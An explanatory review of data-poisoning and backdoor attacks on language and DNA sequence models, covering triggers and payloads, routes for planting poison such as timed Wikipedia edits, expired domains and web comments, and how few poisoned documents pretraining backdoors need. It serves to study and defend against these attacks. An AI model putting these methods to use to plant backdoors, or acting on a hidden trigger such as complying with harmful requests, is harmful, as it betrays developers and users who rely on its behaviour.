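# Data poisoning of trained sequence models and the limits on how often a trigger can fire

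## What is data poisoning in a sequence model?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves in a way that the attacker chose and the developer did not want. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, when the target was a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware classifiers, image recognisers and large language models.

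A sequence model gives a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. A language model is one kind of sequence model, and its tokens are words or pieces of words. In other sequence models, tokens may be fragments of DNA or events in a log. The tokens the model uses to predict the next one are called the context.

### Prediction and loss

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-token prediction with the context "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program generates text by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it to the context and running the model again to get a new distribution. One unusual token early on can therefore change everything after it.

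Course slides from Vassar (2025) describe training a model to predict the next word at each position in a large body of text, using gradient descent (small repeated changes to the model's weights) to reduce the error. No human labels the data, because the correct answer is whatever word comes next in the text. Anyone who can get text into the training data therefore supplies both the input and the answer the model is trained to give.

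The usual error measure is log loss, or cross-entropy. If the model gives probability q(x | c) to the token x that follows context c, the loss at that position is −ln q(x | c), in units called nats. A probability of 1 costs nothing and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6 nats. Training lowers the average over all N positions:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ | cᵢ)

Now group the positions by context. Say that context c occurs n(c) times, and that token x follows it in a share p̂(x | c) of those cases. The same average becomes:

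L = Σ_c [n(c)/N] × [−Σₓ p̂(x | c) ln q(x | c)]

The factor n(c)/N is the visit frequency of context c, measured per position, so each context is weighted only by how often it occurs. Excess loss, the amount by which a model predicts clean data worse than the true next-token probabilities would, uses the same weighting. It is the sum over contexts of the visit frequency times the prediction gap there.

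Suppose a context occurs at one position in a billion, and the model gives probability 0.001 to the token that always follows it. The loss there is 6.9 nats, which is very bad, but it adds only about 7 billionths of a nat to the average. This is one reason attackers choose rare triggers. The arithmetic describes the training objective, but not how a neural network learns. A network uses the same weights for all contexts rather than storing a separate entry for each, so a change meant for one context can affect its predictions in others.

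### Triggers, payloads and backdoors

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on data in which English text switches to German after a set phrase. The trained model also switched to German after that phrase and otherwise continued in English. The phrase is the trigger, the German text is the payload, and the learned link between them is the backdoor. A backdoor leaves behaviour nearly unchanged when the trigger is absent. The German payload is harmless, but the same team also tested a more worrying one, in which a chat model complies with harmful requests only when a trigger follows them.

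A trigger can be a fixed string or a broader property of the text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which covers 65 papers, separates "concrete" triggers, such as an inserted nonsense word, from "meta" triggers, such as a writing style or a type of sentence structure. It divides payloads in the same way, separating a set word or label from a property like an insulting tone or a political slant. Defenders can search a dataset for an odd string far more easily than for a type of sentence structure.

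Some poisoning uses no trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested three backdoors and one such attack, which they call belief manipulation. It makes a model favour one product over another or state a false fact, and it can affect every user who asks about the topic, even if the attacker takes no part in the conversation.

Availability poisoning, as NIST calls it, degrades the whole model in order to make it useless. In an early case, researchers fed a spam filter junk mail stuffed with words from legitimate messages, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. This damage usually shows up in standard performance figures, whereas targeted and backdoor attacks change the output on only a small set of inputs. The "denial-of-service" attack studied by Souly and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues is a backdoor rather than availability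 poisoning, despite its name, because it makes the model produce gibberish only after a trigger.

### Three kinds of access

An attacker's options depend on where they can intervene. Pretraining is the long initial run on text mostly from the web. An attacker can add data at this stage without inside access, but has little control over the training. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert documents but does not know the model's architecture and cannot control the order in which the documents are used or what the developer does afterwards. In most of their experiments, the attacker controls 0.1% of the data, or a billion tokens in every trillion.

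Fine-tuning follows pretraining and uses a much smaller set of examples, typically instructions with good answers, to turn the raw model into an assistant. Poison added at this stage directly affects the behaviour that users see. Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks more potent but arguably less practical, because companies often check and curate this data by hand. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often write the data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, but they concede that the feasibility of this route is "less well studied".

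Changing the weights gives the attacker the most control. They can train or edit a model with any loss function and then offer it for download. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning, and note that the literature often uses "poisoning" for both. This attack is practical because many developers build on models they did not train. At the time of their review, the four most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face had over 250 million downloads between them.

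A result obtained with one kind of access does not carry over to another. In the "sleeper agents" experiments, Hubinger and colleagues put a backdoor into a model and found that later safety training might not remove it. Zhang and colleagues do not dispute that the backdoor can persist, but they object that it was added by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, after pretraining and before safety training, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would ever have access at that point. This limits what the finding implies about an attacker who can only post text on the web.

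### How researchers measure a backdoor

Four measures recur in the research:

| Measure | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Inputs with the trigger | Share on which the payload appears |
| Clean accuracy | Inputs without the trigger | Share on which the payload does not appear |
| Near-trigger accuracy | Inputs with a similar but distinct string | Share on which the payload does not appear |
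| Perplexity of generated text | Text the model produces, with or without the trigger | Exponential of the average log loss per token |

The table uses Souly and colleagues' definitions of clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy for the language switch. An attacker wants the first three measures to equal 1. The amount by which clean or near-trigger accuracy falls below 1 is the rate of false activation, in which the payload appears without the intended trigger.

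In much of the literature, "clean accuracy" instead means how well the poisoned model does its ordinary task on clean inputs. By Souly and colleagues' definition, a model that never switches to German without the trigger scores perfectly, even if its English is terrible. Fendley and colleagues propose the term "clean performance" for the broader idea. They also let the success function behind the attack success rate take any value between 0 and 1, so a slightly toxic answer can count as a partial success.

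Perplexity is useful when the payload is gibberish. A perplexity of 100 means that the typical token had a probability of about 1%. Zhang and colleagues score each response with a separate judge model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and count anything above 100 as gibberish. Souly and colleagues compare text generated with and without the trigger, and treat a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The two thresholds are not interchangeable, because 50 is a change in perplexity rather than a level. Perplexity is little help for fluent payloads, because a polite, well-written answer to a dangerous request may well have low perplexity. Souly and colleagues use another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether a model has complied with harmful requests.

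### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers test a model on inputs that resemble normal use. The trigger is out of distribution for these tests, meaning it is absent or too rare to affect the score. But the attacker has repeated it in the training data as often as needed for the model to learn it, so the model has a backdoor that the developer's tests don't detect.

If, for example, a trigger occurs in one request in a million, a test of 10,000 ordinary requests has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if the trigger did appear, one bad answer would change the score by only 0.01 percentage points, which most people would attribute to noise.

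Experiments are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters with the gibberish backdoor. With the trigger in the prompt, the models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, even after post-training. Without it, the perplexity of their text was indistinguishable from that of clean models. The attack success rate would expose the backdoor, but nobody can measure it without knowing the trigger. Researchers who planted the trigger know it, but a developer with a suspect model usually doesn't and can only measure how the model behaves without it.

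### How realistic is access to training data?

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could alter training data, which papers on poisoning had for years assumed. One of their attacks targeted image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, and for 60 dollars an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in a dataset of 400 million. The team checked two such datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

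Their other attack targets language models trained on Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot even if it is later reverted. The snapshot process went through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have estimated when it would reach a given page and made the edit just before then, leaving little time for a revert. The team estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The estimate combines the error in predicted snapshot times with revert delays from 18 months of edit history, in which about 32% of reverts took more than an hour.

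The figure leaves out limits on edit rates and bans on IP addresses, which the researchers say would probably keep a real attacker below it. It also assumes the best timing offset, picked with hindsight. Two other assumptions lower the figure, because it counts only one attempt per article and uses the cautious end of the range for each uncertain snapshot time. The researchers made no edits, for ethical reasons, so they did not test the figure on the live site. The same method gave values from 0.95% to 25.3% for 35 other languages, with a median of 8.2%. The values vary mostly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.

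Carlini and colleagues disclosed the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged it. Carlini's team proposed either taking articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for a while and applying any reverts that trusted editors make during the delay. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverts caught from 50% to 90%.

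All of this describes Wikipedia's procedure as it stood in 2022, and 6.5% of Wikipedia is a much smaller share of a training set. Souly and colleagues convert it to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models, which implies that Wikipedia makes up roughly 4% of Dolma. By a newer count, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset's successor. The two figures describe different datasets, and one may reflect tokens and the other documents, but a sixtyfold gap is a good reason to treat the 0.27% with caution.

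The newer count comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who looked at the rest of the web, and in particular at public comment sections. They followed a comment through each step between a web page and a training set:

- Of 181,857 pages sampled from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments.
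- When the team replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of pages, 71.9% of them survived the conversion to plain text.
- Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality that the makers of Dolma 3 use.

Multiplying these gives a 0.13% probability that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset, the number Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that have one, the probability is about 4%.

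Their estimate also has weak points. The team simulated the injections, except for posts to test sites it ran itself. A page with visible comments may have defences against bots that do not appear in its stored copy. The filters are those of one open dataset, and commercial developers may crawl and filter quite differently. The team did rule out automated advertisements as a route, because their text never reached the plain-text output.

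Poisoned text that gets into the training data may also have little effect on the final model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of tokens came from text favouring one company over a rival. After pretraining, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data reduced the difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

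## Why are rarely seen contexts easier to poison?

### A model that only counts

The simplest sequence model is a table of counts. It records how often each token followed each context in the training data, and it predicts tokens in those proportions. Training pushes any model that can set its predictions for each context separately toward these same predictions, because the log loss for a context is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares.

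Suppose a context occurs n times in the clean data and the payload follows it naturally with probability q. An attacker adds m examples in which the payload always follows. The context now occurs n + m times, and the payload follows in nq + m of those cases, so the model gives the payload this probability:

P = (nq + m) / (n + m)

With 250 injected examples and a payload that never follows the context naturally (q = 0), the result depends heavily on n:

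| Natural count (n) | Probability of the payload |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

When a context never appears in the clean data, the model's only training examples for it are the attacker's, but when it appears a million times, the attacker's examples compete with a million clean ones that continue differently.

The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so adding clean text makes no difference unless that text contains the context. Souly and colleagues found that the success of their attacks depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean data, as the formula predicts for a trigger that never occurs in clean text. For a trigger that does occur there, n grows with the dataset, and so does the amount of poisoned text the attack needs.

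To find that cost, set P equal to a target probability t. Then t(n + m) = nq + m, and collecting the terms in m gives:

m = n(t − q) / (1 − t)

With q = 0, an attacker needs as many injected examples as natural ones for the payload to follow the context 50% of the time, nine times as many for 90%, and 99 times as many for 99%. If the number of injected examples, m, is fixed, the formula limits how often the payload can follow a common context.

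The formula doesn't specify how many of the preceding tokens count as "the context". With only the last token, n may be in the millions, but with the last 50 tokens, n is zero for almost any text, because most passages of that length occur only once. A neural network can use any of the preceding tokens, and which ones it uses for a given prediction depends on what it has learned.

### Poisoned DNA models

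In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained DNA models from scratch on poisoned data. Their results allow a fairly direct test of the counting model. DNA models predict the next piece of a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T. Biologists use them to judge the effects of mutations and design new sequences.

The team used two model designs that divide DNA into tokens differently. A 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2 treats every letter as a token. GENERator, with 800 million parameters, cuts the sequence into blocks of six letters, which gives 4,096 possible DNA tokens. Each model trained on 22 to 24 billion tokens.

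They tried three triggers in each design:

- The TATA box is a short sequence found near the start of many genes.
- The CTCF site is a sequence to which CTCF, a protein that helps to fold chromosomes, attaches itself.
- The nullomer is a sequence that occurs nowhere in the training corpus.

To make a poisoned example, the team took a window of real DNA (the stretch the model processes at once), inserted the trigger at a random position, and overwrote the next 1,000 to 2,000 letters with a fixed payload. The payload was a long run of the letter A for the TATA box and the CTCF site, and a short repeating sequence for the nullomer. They then tested each model on 50 prompts of real DNA ending in the trigger, 15 prompts with the trigger alone, and 50 prompts of real DNA without it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact payload.

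The table gives the share of training windows that had to be poisoned before the attack success rate passed 80%.

| Trigger | Evo 2 | GENERator |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF site | About 0.6% | About 0.55% |
| TATA box | Between 0.63% and 0.76% | Never, at doses up to 2% |
| Nullomer | About 0.69% | About 0.80% |

Below a dose of about 0.35%, no trigger had a detectable effect in either model. Above that, success rates rose steeply. For the CTCF site in Evo 2, the success rate rose from 14% at a dose of 0.42% to 100% at 0.69%. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned and clean models had nearly identical perplexity throughout.

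The counting model does not explain why poisoning has no effect below a rate of 0.35%. The nullomer never occurs in the clean data, so a table of counts would give its payload a probability of 100% after a single poisoned example. In the Evo 2 run, however, 0.35% of just the first tenth of the training windows is about 1,000 examples. A network evidently needs a lot of repetition to learn a link between trigger and payload, even when no clean example contradicts it.

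Both models also learned the nullomer trigger most slowly, although it is the rarest. That may have nothing to do with the trigger, because its payload was a repeating sequence, which is probably harder to learn than the run of one letter used with the other triggers.

The doses are shares of training windows. A GENERator window is about 98,000 letters long, and the trigger and payload take up about 1,000 of them, so a dose of 1% of windows is only about 0.01% of the letters. Koilakos and colleagues put most of the poison late in training, with half of it in the last 29% of the run for Evo 2. This left clean data little time to undo the effect, so they describe their doses as lower bounds. They also read each curve from successive checkpoints of a single run, so models with a higher dose had always trained for longer too.

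### Why the TATA box failed in GENERator

GENERator splits its version of the TATA-box trigger into two tokens. The second, ATATAT, is the third most frequent token in the training data, with about 31 million occurrences. The payload followed the trigger about 27,000 times in the poisoned examples.

Koilakos and colleagues define the exposure ratio as the number of injected examples per natural occurrence of the trigger's last token. It is 0.00087 for the TATA box, 0.0045 for the CTCF site and 0.0039 for the nullomer.

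They attribute the failure to the model relying mainly on ATATAT to predict what comes after the TATA box. Each natural occurrence of ATATAT trains the model to predict its usual successors, most often another ATATAT, and the 31 million natural occurrences outweigh the 27,000 poisoned ones. They compare using this trigger to using "the" as a trigger in English.

The counting model makes this explanation easy to check, because when q = 0 the odds of the payload, P/(1 − P), are exactly m/n. If a model used only the last token, its odds of producing the payload would therefore equal the exposure ratio. The next table compares this prediction with the prediction for a model that uses the whole trigger, and with the median probability that the poisoned GENERator models assigned to the first token of the payload.

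| Trigger | Tokens in trigger | Exposure ratio | Counting on the last token | Counting on the whole trigger | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 2 | 0.00087 | 0.25% | 100% | 0.21% |
| CTCF site | 3 | 0.0045 | 0.49% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Nullomer | 4 | 0.0039 | 0.42% | 100% | 99.8% |

The last-token predictions include a small natural rate q. For the TATA box, q is 0.16%, the share of ATATAT occurrences in the clean data that are followed by the payload's first token. For the other two, q is the probability the clean model gave the payload, 0.05% and 0.03%.

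Counting only occurrences of the last token fits the TATA box surprisingly well but is wrong by a factor of about 200 for the other two triggers. To reach 99.9% for the CTCF site, a model that looked only at the last token would need about a thousand poisoned examples for every natural occurrence of that token. The actual model had one poisoned example for every 224 natural occurrences, so it must have used more of the trigger than its last token.

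The count for the whole trigger is zero in all three cases. The nullomer does not occur in the corpus, and the team removed every window containing either of the other two triggers from GENERator's training data. These windows held 462 natural occurrences of the TATA-box trigger and 2 of the CTCF trigger. An attacker who can only add data could not remove them, so the test is somewhat easier than a real attack. The removal probably made little difference, since 27,000 poisoned examples against 462 natural ones would still give a probability of 98%. The team left the natural occurrences in Evo 2's data, 17 for the TATA box and 3 for the CTCF site, and both attacks worked.

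But a counting model that uses the whole trigger as context predicts that the TATA box should have worked in GENERator too. Neither version of the counting model correctly predicts the results for all three triggers. A model that relied on the whole trigger for the CTCF site and the nullomer, but on little more than the last token for the TATA box, would match the measurements.

Evo 2 gives another reason to doubt that the last token alone determines whether a trigger works. Each trigger's last token there is a single letter, which would occur roughly 6 billion times if the four letters were equally common. A 1% dose is about 29,000 poisoned windows, so the exposure ratio is around 0.000005. This is less than a hundredth of the ratio at which the TATA box failed in GENERator, yet all three triggers worked in Evo 2. A single letter is almost no help in predicting what comes next, so a model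 that reads letter by letter has to combine many of them, whereas GENERator can often predict reasonably well from one six-letter block.

The last tokens of the successful triggers are not particularly rare either. With 22 billion positions shared among 4,096 tokens, the average token occurs more than 5 million times. The exposure ratios imply that the last tokens of the CTCF site and the nullomer occur 6 or 7 million times each, assuming the same 27,000 poisoned examples. By this arithmetic, the CTCF token is only about five times rarer than ATATAT, although Koilakos and colleagues say at one point that it is "three orders of magnitude rarer". It is about a thousand places lower in the frequency ranking.

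### Did the model ignore the first half of the trigger?

To find out which tokens the prediction depends on, the team replaced one trigger token at a time with another of similar frequency. They measured the change in the model's next-token prediction as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability distributions before and after the replacement. The divergence is zero if nothing changes and, like log loss, is measured in nats. They averaged it over 50 prompts with ten replacements each.

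Replacing the first token of the TATA box shifted the prediction by 0.107 nats, and replacing the second, ATATAT, shifted it by 0.295 nats. For the CTCF site, the shifts were 0.113, 0.155 and 0.217 nats from the first token to the last. Replacing any one of the nullomer's four tokens shifted the prediction by between 0.64 and 1.12 nats, and the third token produced the largest shift. Koilakos and colleagues conclude that the first token of the TATA box contributes too little for the model to learn an exception for the pair of tokens.

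This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test used the clean model. It shows that in ordinary DNA the token before ATATAT has little bearing on what follows, but poisoned training data rewards using that token in a way that clean data does not. The first token of the CTCF site had almost the same effect in the clean model (0.113 nats against 0.107), and that backdoor worked, although the CTCF trigger also has a middle token that the model can use.

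The training objective favoured learning the backdoor as an exception. The two-token trigger never occurs in GENERator's clean training data, so a model could have given the payload a probability near 1 after the trigger and left its other predictions unchanged. This would have lowered its loss on the poisoned examples without changing its loss on anything else. The backdoor failed because the model did not learn to do this within 7,000 training steps.

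One possible reason comes from work on much smaller models. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trained a simplified transformer on sequences from a five-token vocabulary, in which each token depends on the two before it. The loss first fell to a plateau, where the model predicted from the previous token alone. It fell again only after part of the network began to use the earlier token too. The paper calls such plateaus "near-stationary points", where the slope of the loss is so slight that gradient descent makes little progress.

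GENERator may have been stuck on a plateau of this kind for the TATA box. The 31 million natural occurrences of ATATAT would have kept the model predicting from the last token alone, while only 27,000 examples trained it to use the token before that as well. If so, a longer training run or a higher dose might have installed the backdoor. This is a guess, since a five-token toy problem is much simpler than a genome and the team did not test doses above 2%.

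Trigger length could also explain the result. The TATA box has the most common last token, but it is also the shortest of the three triggers, with two tokens where the others have three and four. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train GENERator on a longer trigger that ends in ATATAT, or on a two-token trigger with a less common ending.

Three triggers are also too few to establish a threshold. One failed at an exposure ratio of 0.00087 and the other two succeeded at 0.0039 and 0.0045, with no data in the wide range between failure and success. The Evo 2 results also show that any threshold would depend on how the model divides its input into tokens. Koilakos and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the limit on which triggers work, but a defender who treated an exposure ratio below 0.001 as safe would have been wrong about every trigger in Evo 2.

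### Rare and common words in text classifiers

Studies of text classifiers give a more direct comparison because researchers can run the same attack with many different trigger words. A classifier assigns a label to a whole text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. The attacker inserts the trigger word into some training reviews and changes the labels of those reviews.

Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, measured the smallest share of poisoned reviews that gave an attack success rate above 90%. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, as the classifier. The share rose almost in a straight line with the share of reviews in which the trigger word naturally occurred, and they drew a lower bound under their results:

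poisoned share ≥ 0.092 × (share of reviews containing the word) + 0.15

The team describes a typical requirement as around 1%, so both shares make sense only as percentages. A word that occurs in 10% of reviews would then require poisoning at least 1.07% of the data, and a word that occurs in none would require 0.15%.

The counting model predicts the straight line, because m is proportional to n for any given target, but it does not predict the constant of 0.15%. In a training set of 42,500 reviews, the size the team lists for this dataset, that constant comes to about 64 poisoned examples for a word with no competition. Like the dead zone in the DNA experiment, it suggests that a network needs a minimum number of poisoned examples regardless of the natural count.

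The measured slope is also only about a fortieth of what counting would give. Half of the reviews are positive, so q = 0.5, and by counting, reaching t = 0.9 would take four poisoned reviews for every natural one. The comparison is rough, because a classifier outputs whichever label is more likely. The trigger only has to make "positive" the more likely of two labels, whereas in a sequence model it has to make the payload more likely than thousands of other possible tokens. A modest increase in the probability of "positive" can therefore change the label of a lukewarm review, while a 0.49% chance of the payload in GENERator is a failure.

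Other classifier studies also find that rarer triggers work better, but they differ on how much. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) poisoned 5% of a film-review dataset and tested the triggers "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous", listed from most to least frequent. Success rose notably as the words became rarer. *BadNL* (2020) reports success near 100% for most word frequencies, with only a slight advantage for rare words. If an attack uses far more poison than it needs, even common words will reach the maximum success rate, so that rate won't show how much less poison the rare words need. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the smallest sufficient dose.

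Theoretical work on classifiers supports this. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) replaces counts with probability densities and assumes that the victim's classifier is optimal for the poisoned data. Triggered samples then dominate more easily where clean data is sparse, for the same reason that m outweighs a small n. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), the best trigger moves an input in the direction where the density of clean data falls most. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that for models trained with squared error, the best direction is the one along which clean data varies least. In each case, the trigger moves the input to a region with little clean data to counteract the poisoned samples.

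### When common tokens work

Some attacks succeed with common tokens, which seems to conflict with the claim that rarely seen contexts are easier to poison. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on classifiers trained on bank clients' transaction histories, in which each token is a code for a type of merchant. One task was to predict whether a client was about to leave the bank. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training sequences by adding tokens to the end and flipping the label.

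Popular codes, those that make up at least 1% of all tokens, worked as triggers, but the attacker had to add four or five of them. Codes that make up 0.1% or less took one or two, and codes in between took three or four. A likely explanation is that four or five copies of a popular code at the end of a history are much rarer than the code itself, so repeating the code creates a rare context.

Text attacks use the same approach. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports that earlier attacks usually used rare words as triggers, but it also notes attacks whose trigger is several common words in one sentence. Each word may occur thousands of times in the clean data while the combination hardly ever does. As the CTCF site showed, a network can learn to respond to the combination even when its last token occurs millions of times.

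A common word can also be rare in a particular position. "Director" is common in film reviews, for example, but few reviews have it in one specific place. When Li and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of reviews with "director" in a fixed position, the attack succeeded 99.56% of the time, but it succeeded only 22.85% of the time when they poisoned the same share with the word in random positions.

This helps to explain an apparent counterexample from fine-tuned language models. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to begin their reply with "Sure" when a harmful request ended in a trigger word. The common word "make" worked about as well as "xylophone" or a rare Chinese character. With the trigger present, the share of replies that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set held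 1,000 examples or 10,000.

The setting differs from the DNA experiment in several ways, each of which reduces competition from natural examples of the trigger. The trigger was always the last word of the request, and few people end a request with "make". The fine-tuning set was also tiny. The word "make" must have occurred an enormous number of times in the pretraining data, but pretraining was over, so those occurrences no longer counteracted the poison. GENERator, by contrast, trained on natural examples of ATATAT alongside the poisoned ones until the end of the run.

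For every poisoned example, Tan and colleagues also included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The model can learn from these pairs that the last word separates the two cases. When the team removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones instead, it took about 150 poisoned examples for the share of "Sure" replies to reach 100%. This fits the idea that the contrast helps, although the test requests were then also of a different kind from the training ones.

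Even here, the common word was a slightly worse trigger. With fewer than about 100 poisoned examples, models trained on "make" varied more in how often they said "Sure" when the trigger was absent than models trained on rare triggers.

The counting model does not account for the contrast between clean and poisoned examples. In its formula, a clean example without the context has no effect, and one with it can only dilute the poison. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which clean examples strengthened a triggered trait. With 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, the model showed the trait at a rate of 70%. With 150,000 of each, the rate was only 26%, despite more than thirty times as much poison. The paper explains this with a simplified regression model. When trained only on poisoned examples, that model hardly links the behaviour to the trigger, since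 every example contains both. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, clean data weakened the trait, as simple dilution would suggest, and in some experiments general instruction data unrelated to the task made no difference.

Common tokens work better when the backdoor has to pass from one model to another. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". If the teacher has a backdoor, the student can learn it only from traces in that training data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that backdoors with more frequent trigger tokens transferred better. One of its methods picks frequent words that never all appear together in the expected dataset. Parts of the trigger then appear often in the student's training data, while the full trigger stays rare enough not to reveal the backdoor. In the counting model, a rare token keeps n low, but here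 it also keeps m low, because the attacker does not write the student's data and depends on the tokens appearing there naturally.

A recent pretraining experiment appears to reverse the usual ranking. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch with 0.1% poisoned data and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was a string of unusual symbols, and the other was a family of ordinary-looking file paths. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the ordinary-looking trigger produced the malicious action at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for the unusual string.

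We can learn little about frequency from this comparison. The file path was part of the user's request, so the agent had to take it into account, whereas the unusual string was in a block of unrelated text attached to the task. A variant of the test that put the string at a random position gave a similar result of 12.5%. An ordinary-looking string may also be rare. The clean pretraining data may contain very few file paths of this kind, in which case both triggers were rare in that data and something else caused the difference in results.

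Attackers have reason to choose rare triggers because they are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident, so their popularity among researchers is also not evidence that models learn them more easily. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) studies an attack in which the trigger word appears in the model's own answer. The word used is "dormant", chosen partly because it is rare in three collections of chat data. But the word also has to come up readily when the attacker steers the conversation towards it, which rules out the rarest words.

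## How many poisoned samples does an attack need during pretraining?

Researchers have stated the amount of poisoned pretraining data an attack needs either as a percentage of the data or as a number of documents. For large models, these lead to very different estimates. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for its Llama 3 models. An attack that needs 0.001% of the data would require 150 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 89,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, whereas 250 documents might be enough if the number needed is fixed.

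### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which brought the smallest dataset down to 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents, 72 in all.

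The trigger was `<SUDO>`, and the payload was gibberish. The team tested each model on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end.

The attack failed in every model trained on 100 poisoned documents and worked in every model trained on 250 or 500. When the attack worked, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, well above the team's threshold of 50. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

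A required percentage cannot explain these results. The clearest comparison is between models of the same size, here 2 billion parameters:

| Poisoned documents | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 billion | 0.00084% | Failed |
| 250 | 80 billion | 0.00053% | Worked |

The attack failed at the higher percentage and worked at the lower one.

Three doses allow only a rough estimate, however. The final results would have been the same if the requirement had risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, has published charts of each model's progress during training, which give a better estimate. In the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to respond to the trigger about 45% of the way through training,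 the two larger models at 55% to 60%, and the smallest model at about 75%. These points correspond to between 110 and 190 poisoned documents. A dose of 100 is just below that range, so the attack may have failed narrowly. The smallest model also needed the most documents, whereas it would have needed the fewest if the requirement were a fixed percentage of the training data.

The charts also show the same model at different poisoning rates. A run with 500 poisoned documents reaches its 150th after 30% of training, and a run with 250 reaches it after 60%. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began responding after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both kinds of run, although the runs with 250 had by then processed twice as much clean text.

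The number of poisoned documents is an imprecise measure because documents vary in length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The experiments used documents of similar length, so they do not show whether an attack's success depends on the number of documents or on the number of times the payload follows the trigger. The count also covers only documents that reach the final dataset, and Graf and colleagues estimate that most attempts to plant one fail.

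### Does it matter how the poison is spread out?

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute, using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). The team took a 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its original training run and continued training it with the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German.

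They first varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though reaching that number took 50 times as much data at the lowest share as at the highest.

They then varied how the poison was distributed among batches, the sets of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. A Pythia batch has 1,024 examples. The team poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch, and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Denser batches required more poisoned samples in total, but at a given density, the gap between poisoned batches made no difference to the number needed.

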